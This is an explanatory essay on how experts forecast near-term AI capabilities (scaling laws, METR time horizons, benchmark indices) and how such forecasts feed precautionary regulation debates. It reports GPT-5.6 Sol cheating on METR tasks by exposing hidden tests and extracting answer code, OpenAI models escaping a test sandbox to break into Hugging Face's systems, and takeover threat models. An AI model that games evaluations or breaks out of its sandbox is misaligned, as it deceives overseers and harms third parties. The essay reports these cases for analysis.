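# Expert Forecasts of Near-Term AI Capabilities and Their Use in Debates over Precautionary Regulation

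## What is a forecast of near-term AI capability, and when is a rule precautionary?

A forecast of near-term AI capability is a statement of what AI systems will be able to do by some date in the next few months or years. Scientists, AI companies and research groups make these forecasts, mostly about frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Politicians and campaigners cite the forecasts in disputes over precautionary regulation. A rule is precautionary when a government imposes it before anyone has proven harm, because the possible harm is serious.

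Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI, was due to address the EU's 27 national leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Two days before, he explained what he planned to tell them. He had been warning audiences that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. Then he heard Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, who in Hinton's paraphrase thinks "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months" (Freedom Bunker, *That's Terrifying*, 2026). After the meeting, the Irish premier, Micheál Martin, told reporters that Hinton had argued strongly for global regulation of AI (McCurry, *AI should be for benefit rather than 'ruination' of mankind*). The leaders agreed to return to the subject on 5 February 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*).

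### Capability, risk and recommendation

That episode contains three separate claims, which people who retell it often treat as one. "AI will be smarter than people within 18 months" is a capability forecast, because it concerns what systems can do, and its truth doesn't depend on how they use that ability. "AI may take control away from people" is a risk forecast, because it concerns harm. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the published text of his lectures, begins with a risk forecast, "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". "Governments should regulate AI globally" is a policy recommendation, and no measurement of an AI model could settle it alone.

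Newspapers mixed up the three within days. The Bulgarian paper 24 Chasa, citing the Daily Mail, opened its report by saying that AI could escape human control within three years and that Hinton would warn the leaders of this. But later in the report, the three-year figure is attributed to Christiano, and Hinton's remark about 18 months is about systems smarter than people.

A line of arithmetic shows why the capability claim does not carry the risk claim with it. If an AI takeover requires AI of a certain ability, then

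P(takeover by 2029) = P(AI of that ability by 2029) × P(takeover by 2029, given such AI)

Suppose, for illustration, that two people both put the first factor at 60%. One thinks developers will probably keep such systems under control and puts the second factor at 1%, while the other puts it at 20%. Their risk forecasts are then 0.6% and 12%, a twentyfold gap even though they agree about the technology. Hinton's statements show that capability and risk forecasts can move separately. In December 2024 he said that most experts expected smarter-than-human AI probably within 20 years, and he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20%, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024). By late 2026 he was speaking of ten years, and then 18 months, while press reports still gave his risk figure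 as 10 to 20%.

Recommending a measure to address a risk also requires judging what the measure would cost, whether it would work, and how much risk a society should accept. Expertise in neural networks does not supply these judgments. McCurry reported Martin as saying that Hinton had presented himself in Dublin as "a scientist, not a policy expert". Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which assesses what AI can do and what risks follow. He made a similar distinction between roles when he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that "the ball is in policymakers' hands".

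Other forecasters distinguish their forecasts from their recommendations. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The group's later scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", has much the same year-by-year form, but Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that it is "not a prediction, it's a recommendation". It assumes that the government follows the group's advice. A reader who mistook it for a forecast would think the group is much more optimistic than it is.

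Hinton's favourite comparison blurs the boundary between a forecast and a decision about how to respond to it. He tells people that they would not board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, according to Ajker Patrika, a Bengali-language newspaper that summarised his interview with the Guardian. The 10% is a risk forecast, but the refusal to board also depends on what the journey is worth and whether another bus is coming, which are the kinds of questions people argue about in AI policy.

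### The parts of a usable forecast

A forecast that someone can act on and later check has five parts: an event, the date by which it would happen, a probability, the conditions under which the forecast holds, and a way to tell whether the event happened.

The sentence "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months" has only one of these, a fairly clear date of around May 2028. "This stuff" could mean AI that beats people at most intellectual work, AI that beats the best people at everything, or the loss of control that Christiano's lectures describe. "Might" could mean a probability of 3% or 60%. Hinton attached no condition, and on 1 June 2028 nobody will be able to show that the statement was wrong. It would be unfair to expect more of it, since it is a spoken remark and a paraphrase, but remarks of this kind are often what politicians hear. Others are even vaguer. In June 2026, *The ‘godfather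 of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Hinton's view that AI would be much smarter than people "and soon", which gives no date. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported a September statement in which Christiano himself spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

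Here is one way to repair the 18-month statement. The figures are invented, and neither Hinton nor Christiano has endorsed them.

> There is a 50% probability that, by 31 May 2028, at least one frontier model will complete, without human help, 80 of 100 research projects that each take a specialist a month. An evaluator independent of the developer will keep the projects secret until the test and mark the results. The forecast lapses if governments or the leading developers deliberately slow the training of frontier models before that date.

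The hundred projects and their marking scheme form a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Using a benchmark makes it possible to check whether the forecast event has happened, but it also makes the forecast narrower than the original idea. A model could pass the test and still fail at much that a competent person does, such as running a department or winning a client's trust. Supporting the broader claim requires either a broader test or an argument that connects this test's result to the broader claim.

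The condition in the last sentence of the repaired version matters because a warning can change what happens. Suppose that European leaders believed the warning and slowed development, and that by June 2028 no model had passed. The condition keeps that result from counting for or against anyone. Without it, the forecast would count as a failure, even though the forecaster might have been right about what was coming. People also tend to drop conditions when they repeat a number. Christiano told his audience that developing AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". In the same passage, he said he hoped for a much lower probability because he did not expect developers to take that path. He added that any number was a subjective opinion, since no model or class of past cases could supply one. Writing that Christiano puts the risk of takeover at 50%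 omits both the condition and the caveat.

He was more exact about the event. He defines takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as people do now. Under this definition, a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one individual against the US military. Borderline cases are still open to dispute, but the definition excludes many others. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was less specific when he wrote in November 2026 that humanity might "no longer be in control of our future" within three to twelve months. Readers immediately asked what he meant. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" answered that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. The exchange appears in thezvi, the newsletter of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

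A single outcome can hardly prove a probability wrong. If Hinton says 10% and nothing happens, he may well have been right. But people can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 40% chance, about twenty should occur. Freedom Bunker reported that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has said of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong". That complaint can only apply to predictions whose dates have passed, and the three decades covered by Hinton's 10 to 20% risk estimate are not over. Huang's other objection, that the figure is "not grounded on science", is harder to dismiss, because Christiano grants something close to it for his own numbers.

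A single surprise is some evidence about a forecaster's judgment. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to the way AI progress sped up in 2026. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in twenty-five events given a 4% chance should happen, so this one doesn't discredit Kokotajlo. But if a rival had given the same development a 40% chance, the outcome would favour the rival's way of thinking by ten to one.

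### Milestones with different names and different dates

An AI timeline is a forecaster's expected date, or spread of dates, for a named milestone in AI. Forecasters often summarise the spread by its median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Timelines differ in which event they forecast, and Mowshowitz lists six kinds in current use: time until a system has particular abilities, until AI has some effect on the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. Some of these are capability milestones and some are harms, but all are called "AI timelines" in print.

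The names of the capability milestones cause as much confusion. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though writers draw the line in different places. Superintelligence is a higher bar. Mowshowitz uses the term to mean roughly AI that can do almost everything better than you, but in the same post he also applies it to a system that can fully automate AI research, a narrower skill. An automated researcher only needs to be capable in its own field. The AI Futures Project defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that can do all AI research better than the best humans. It distinguishes this from Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work.

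Its November 2026 forecasts show why separating the two milestones is useful, despite their clumsy names. All the group's forecasters thought that the superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but their probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ran from 35 to 65%. A headline announcing "superintelligence in 2027" would blur this difference. The forecasts specify an event, a date, probabilities and a condition. Their weak spot is the test, because an evaluator cannot quickly assess performance across "all AI research".

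Fixing the milestone also makes it clear which forecasters disagree. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he and the AI Futures Project disagree about the same event. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, a summary of a panel discussion, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects "Nobel laureate-level AI" in 2026 to 2027, and lists his estimate under predictions about AGI. Whether his date conflicts with anyone else's depends on whether such a system would count as AGI, or could do all AI research, which is unclear from the labels.

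### The precautionary principle

Governments had rules for acting on uncertain science long before anyone applied them to AI. The idea probably began in German environmental law in the 1970s. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which states agreed on in 1992. Under this principle, when serious or irreversible harm threatens the environment, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. They may still decline to act for other reasons, such as when a measure costs too much or the threat is minor.

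The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) turned this into something closer to a procedure and extended it from the environment to human, animal and plant health. According to the definition reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Precautionary principle*, the principle applies where the scientific evidence is "insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain" but a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern". Officials should therefore begin with as complete an evaluation as possible and record the uncertainty at each stage. The brief *Precautionary principle: decision making under uncertainty* (2019) takes this to mean that a risk must at least be plausible before the principle applies. The European Commission (2000) explained in its press release that any measure should then be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures,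 based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and open to review as new data arrive. Measures can be as severe as stopping a product's distribution or ordering its withdrawal from the market, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*.

The Rio wording is the usual example of the weak form of the principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction but whoever wants a measure still has to argue for it. The strong form moves the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which advocates of precaution issued in 1998, holds that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Applied to AI, the strong form requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, or perhaps before building it.

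The Commission's text of 2000 falls between the two. It notes that countries that require approval before sale already place the burden of proof on producers, who must do the scientific work to show that a product is safe. Elsewhere, authorities may shift the burden in a particular case, but this "cannot be made a general rule" (EMFs.info, *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found that no definition is universally accepted, though most experts agree that the principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof. An opponent who equates precaution with prohibition is therefore attacking the strong form of the principle, or something stronger.

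The EU has recently come close to both forms in its dealings with AI. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said the EU would convene AI companies to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier", meaning control how fast they build more capable models. This is a mild example of the weak form, since officials act before the feared harm has occurred and nobody has to prove anything. After the Dublin meeting, she described a different idea from the leaders' discussion, comparing AI with medicines, which undergo intense testing before people can use them. If the EU copied the whole system for medicines, including approval, developers would have to demonstrate safety first, which is the strong form. In November 2026 this was still an analogy made at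 a press conference, not a proposed law.

Whether a rule is precautionary depends on the harm it addresses. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that requires better isolation during tests addresses a harm that has already happened. A limit on training more capable models, in case one attempts a takeover, would be precautionary, even if its supporters cite the same break-in as evidence.

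The rules of 1992 and 2000 also fit AI imperfectly. A regulator applying them to a pesticide already has the product and is unsure only about its effects. The most serious worries about AI concern models that nobody has built, so the "preliminary scientific evaluation" that the Commission asks for has to be partly a capability forecast. Under the weak form, officials need this forecast to show reasonable grounds for concern. They need it less under the strong form, because the developer must provide evidence about the finished model, but someone still has to decide in advance which models are capable enough to fall under the rule.

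## How can past trends predict what the next models will do?

Researchers usually forecast what a future model will do by measuring how some quantity has changed across existing models and assuming the trend will continue for a while. The forecast depends on which quantity they measure and which line they fit to the results, so people who agree on every data point can still make forecasts that differ severalfold.

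### Training compute and loss

The oldest method starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Researchers score its predictions by the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that typically gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of about 2.1.

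Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, following a power law. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. This gain is small but dependable, since some of the trends they found span more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws. A developer can train a few small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a model that uses far more compute before training it.

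OpenAI did this with GPT-4 and described the method in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, a and b are constants that OpenAI estimated from small models (b is negative), and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The small runs used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the main run began, for a collection of its own code that it had kept out of the training data, and the final loss landed very close to the curve.

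The curve holds only while developers keep training models in the same way. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. The paper's model, Chinchilla, outperformed an earlier one called Gopher using the same compute and a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A forecaster who had extended the older curve would have underestimated how well a model trained with that compute could perform.

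### Why skills are harder to predict than loss

Politicians deciding whether to regulate AI want to know whether the next model will be able to break into a computer network, and they can't tell that from a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9.

OpenAI also tried to predict what share of short programming problems GPT-4 would solve. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Most of the predictions were close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. In another test, models had to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when the outcome happened to suggest the opposite. Accuracy had fallen as models grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

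Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many surprises of this sort in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, three-digit addition, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply. If dangerous skills emerge in the same way, developers can't foresee them by testing small models.

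Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the marker accepts only a perfect one. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. If the marker gives credit for each correct token, the same models improve steadily. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing marking schemes.

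All-or-nothing marking explains many of the jumps, but possibly not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their loss fell below a threshold, even under marking schemes that give partial credit. Forecasters also often can't choose the marking scheme, because some outcomes they need to predict, such as an attack on a network, either succeed or fail. Steady underlying improvement helps them predict such outcomes only if someone measured it beforehand and knows what level of partial success leads to full success.

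Loss has also become a less reliable guide to how capable a finished model will be. Since 2024, developers have improved models a great deal through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well, and by letting models reason at length before they answer. Loss curves for next-token prediction don't capture these improvements, so forecasters increasingly extrapolate from what released models can do rather than from training inputs.

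### Measuring models in human working time

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began publishing the best-known measure of this kind, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR first assembles tasks in programming and AI research and determines how long people need for each, either by timing hired experts or by having a researcher estimate it. Training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, while training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and passes or fails.

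Next, METR fits a curve to each model's results. In a technical post of March 2026, METR (2026) gave it as

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

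Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an h of 11 hours 59 minutes by this method. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. With those values, the formula gives a success rate of about 98% on one-minute tasks and 81% on one-hour tasks. All these times refer to how long the tasks take people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works unattended for half a day. It may finish a task much faster than a person would.

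The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against each model's release date and draw a straight line through the leading models. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the horizon's doubling time. "We definitely weren't expecting it to be such a clear trend," Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in a New York Times article that ran in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?*. She also said she did not know how long the trend would continue.

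### From a 12-hour horizon to a one-year forecast

If the doubling time d stays constant, a horizon of h₀ today becomes h₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. If we start from 12 hours in February 2026, we need only a value for d to forecast the horizon in February 2027. METR (2026) published several values for d in January 2026, when it released Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of its test.

| Doubling time | Models behind it | Horizon after a year |
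|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Released since 2024 | 206 hours |
| 131 days | Released since 2023 | 83 hours |
| 196 days | Released since 2019 | 44 hours |

At 40 hours a week, these are about five weeks of work, two weeks, and a little over one week. METR describes the slowest pace as doubling every seven months. A doubling time of 207 days, which is closer to exactly seven months, gives 41 hours.

The figures differ because they start from different years. Someone who thinks the methods developers adopted in 2024 will keep producing gains at the same rate should use 89 days, while someone who expects those gains to slow should lean towards the longer series. Readers cannot tell from the arithmetic which view is right. Both figures also have weaknesses. The 89-day figure is based on the fewest models, and METR had to use measurements from the previous version of the test for the three earliest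 models in the 196-day series.

The change of task list alone altered the trend. On the older list, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Extrapolating from 12 hours at that rate gives about 122 hours after a year, compared with 206 at the new list's rate. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and its estimates for older models mostly fell while those for recent models rose. The estimate for one of two GPT-4 versions fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new list is better but concedes that it probably measures a slightly different trend.

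The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, that range becomes about 35 to 455 hours after a year. David Rein of METR urged readers on Twitter to take the noise in the measurement seriously.

### Too few long tasks

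Much of this noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the length at which it fails half the time, and by early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks for the best models. In a progress report that February, METR (2026) called the suite "now nearly saturated".

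METR's horizon estimates behaved oddly near the upper limit of the task lengths it tested. In the March post, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve predicts near-perfect success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. With no very long tasks to constrain the other end of the curve, failures on trivial problems added hours to the estimated horizon.

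Other checks changed the estimate by as much. On the tasks METR has kept private, the Opus 4.6 horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, and nearly all of the difference came from a handful of public AI-research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. The human times are also rough, and METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Because of this noise, the tasks listed as longest are likely to be overestimates, and correcting for this could lower the Opus 4.6 figure by 25 to 40%.

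METR replies that most reasonable changes to the analysis leave the results inside its very wide confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the statistics. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, which lowered some of them by up to 20%.

Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons. If every human time were wrong by the same factor k, every horizon would be wrong by k as well. On a logarithmic scale, this would shift the whole line up or down by log k without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) found roughly this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November. Errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis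 does not rule out one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, the error would grow with task length, which could change the slope. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test this.

The method stopped giving usable numbers for the newest models. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR regards measurements beyond that length as unreliable. METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours". In June, cheating made the measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even less reliable. The model packaged code in its submissions to expose a task's hidden tests, and elsewhere extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimated horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270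 hours, depending on how METR treated those attempts. The Decoder reported that METR considered neither figure a reliable measure of the model's capabilities.

Forecasters extending the trend past mid-2026 have no firm starting point. Opus 4.6, in February, was the last leading model whose estimate had both a lower and an upper bound, and the upper bound was more than ten times the lower.

### Half the time is a low bar

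In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that a model that fails half the time is of little use, and that a chart based on a 50% success rate "does not address reliable performance". He is right about the level of performance, since the length of task Opus 4.6 could complete fell tenfold, from 12 hours to 70 minutes, when METR raised the required success rate from 50% to 80%.

The objection has less force against the growth rate. METR's formula gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. As long as the slope β stays roughly the same from model to model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and doubles equally fast. Witkin, a severe critic of the chart, grants in *Against the METR graph* that the two have risen at similar rates. If β stays roughly constant, a roughly tenfold gap takes about 3.4 doublings to close, so an 80% horizon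 of 12 hours would arrive ten months after the 50% one at the 89-day pace, or 22 months after it at the 196-day pace. That delay matters to a government deciding when to have a rule ready, but it doesn't eliminate the trend.

The same formula would put Opus 4.6's 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but that estimate is unreliable because it depends on success rates on very short tasks, where the curve fits the data worst. So nobody can use the time-horizon data to forecast when AI will do long jobs almost without error, which is what matters if a company wants to leave a system unsupervised.

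Witkin's main complaint is that the tasks differ from real work. A computer can mark all of them, none involves working with or against another agent, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledged these differences when it introduced the measure. Witkin adds that METR's human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative group of people. If real work is harder for AI than the test, the horizon on real work is shorter. The chart doesn't show whether it also grows more slowly.

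### One scale for many benchmarks

Other benchmarks cover more subjects than METR's but stop being useful sooner. Within months or a few years of a benchmark's release, the leading models often score close to 100%, which makes them hard to compare. Before that, a hard benchmark may not show which model is better either, because they all score near zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

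The method assumes that a model m has a single ability C_m, that a benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

using the same S-shaped function as METR's curve. When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores, which in the paper meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model needs to have taken every test. If models A and B share one benchmark and B and C share another, the chain connects A to C.

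Several benchmarks are necessary because an easy one hardly separates strong models. The method assigns WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65, so the formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, they would score 12% and 90%.

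The formula doesn't include time, but when Ho and colleagues plotted the leading models' abilities against their release dates, they found a nearly linear rise of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). They extended this trend three years, from a top score of about 2.65 in late 2025 to around 4.4 in October 2028. That increase is twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

To estimate what such a model could do, Ho and colleagues converted ability into METR's measure. Across models with both scores, the time horizon in minutes was about exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), and the conversion explained 85% of the variation in log horizon. Their forecast for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting C = 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks if a week has 168 hours and 48 if it has 40. The published 17 weeks are therefore probably round-the-clock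 weeks, which would mean tasks that take a specialist a year or more of working time. The forecast also extrapolates twice, first along the ability trend and then along a conversion fitted to models with horizons of a few hours at most.

They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend, including training compute and better training methods. Their estimates imply that if methods stay the same, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of ability, or roughly eight months of progress at the recent pace. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about six each year, although the plausible range runs from one (no saving) to fifty. The trend should flatten if spending on compute slows, and steepen if AI begins to speed up the research.

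Epoch's public index uses a rescaled version with larger numbers. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That month, Epoch estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so Astra's score roughly matched a linear projection.

Combining benchmarks solves the problem of saturation only as long as someone keeps adding harder ones. A single score also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicts, and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models show the reverse. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects which models appear to lead and how fast the field appears to move. For example, on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview seemed to show six months of progress in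 two months in spring 2026, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's scale. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks in which models act on their own. But the outside estimates came from rescaling Anthropic's scores, so they were not an independent check.

Scores also depend on the test's instructions, the software around the model, and how much computing the model may use per question. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, is an extreme case. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with the standard software it uses for every developer's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Someone who compared an earlier model's standard score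 with the higher figure would credit the new model with about 37 points of progress that came from the software. Extrapolating a trend requires scores that all come from the same set-up, and Ho and colleagues admit that the outside scores in their data don't always meet that standard.

### Has progress accelerated?

A straight line is a poor forecast if progress is accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures.

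| Measure | What it contains | First forecast made from data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | June 2024 | Acceleration |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a log scale | Programming and AI-research tasks | January 2024 | Acceleration |
| Combined maths index | Questions from several maths benchmarks | September 2024 | Acceleration |
| WeirdML V2 index | Small machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code | January 2025 | No sign of acceleration |

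They fitted eight curves to each. The simplest is a straight line. Another uses two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for the rest. A third has a single bend, placed where the data favour it. The other five curve upwards, each more sharply than the one before, and the last, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a particular date.

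A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested each curve on results that had not been used to fit it. The researchers fitted the curves to only the earliest models, predicted the scores of models released over the following six months, and recorded the errors. They then added the next observation and repeated the process until they reached the end of the series. They also removed individual observations to see whether a different curve would then forecast best.

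On the three measures that showed acceleration, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. This matches an earlier finding by Ho and colleagues, who searched for a break in the trend and found one in April 2024, after which progress was about 1.95 times faster. But their search has a high rate of false alarms, detecting acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

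The test could not distinguish a one-time shift from a continuing acceleration. Several of the upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate. The forecasts are similar over six months but far apart over three years, because the two lines predict steady progress at the newer pace and the hyperbola predicts runaway progress. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which suggests a further acceleration at one company, at least.

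WeirdML V2 does not clearly show the acceleration seen in the other three measures. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, too little to detect a break in the trend with confidence. The acceleration could also be narrower than it looks, because the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers immediately and reinforcement learning therefore works well. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in skills that can't be checked this way.

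### METR's November 2026 update

METR had been changing its tests for some months when it examined Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September. METR (2026) used five difficult tasks for this evaluation. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It extends the time-horizon chart with much longer tasks and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but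 judgment was weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This answers part of Witkin's complaint, because the test now includes work that a computer cannot easily mark. But it doesn't yet give forecasters a second trend to extrapolate. They can't tell from a pass-or-fail result of zero useful evaluations whether the next model will also score zero, just as they couldn't tell from the near-zero addition scores of small language models in 2022. A partial score for each design, repeated over several generations of models, would be more informative.

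In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same month, Naam argues that forecasters should look at actual use instead. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that its models complete with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Workplace data have a selection problem of their own, since employees choose which tasks to give the models and may keep long ones that a model could have done. Naam's data also cover only five months at one company. But they include the messy work that METR's older tasks left out, and on that work the doubling times in METR's January release look too short.

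## How do surveys, forecasting panels and scenario teams arrive at their dates?

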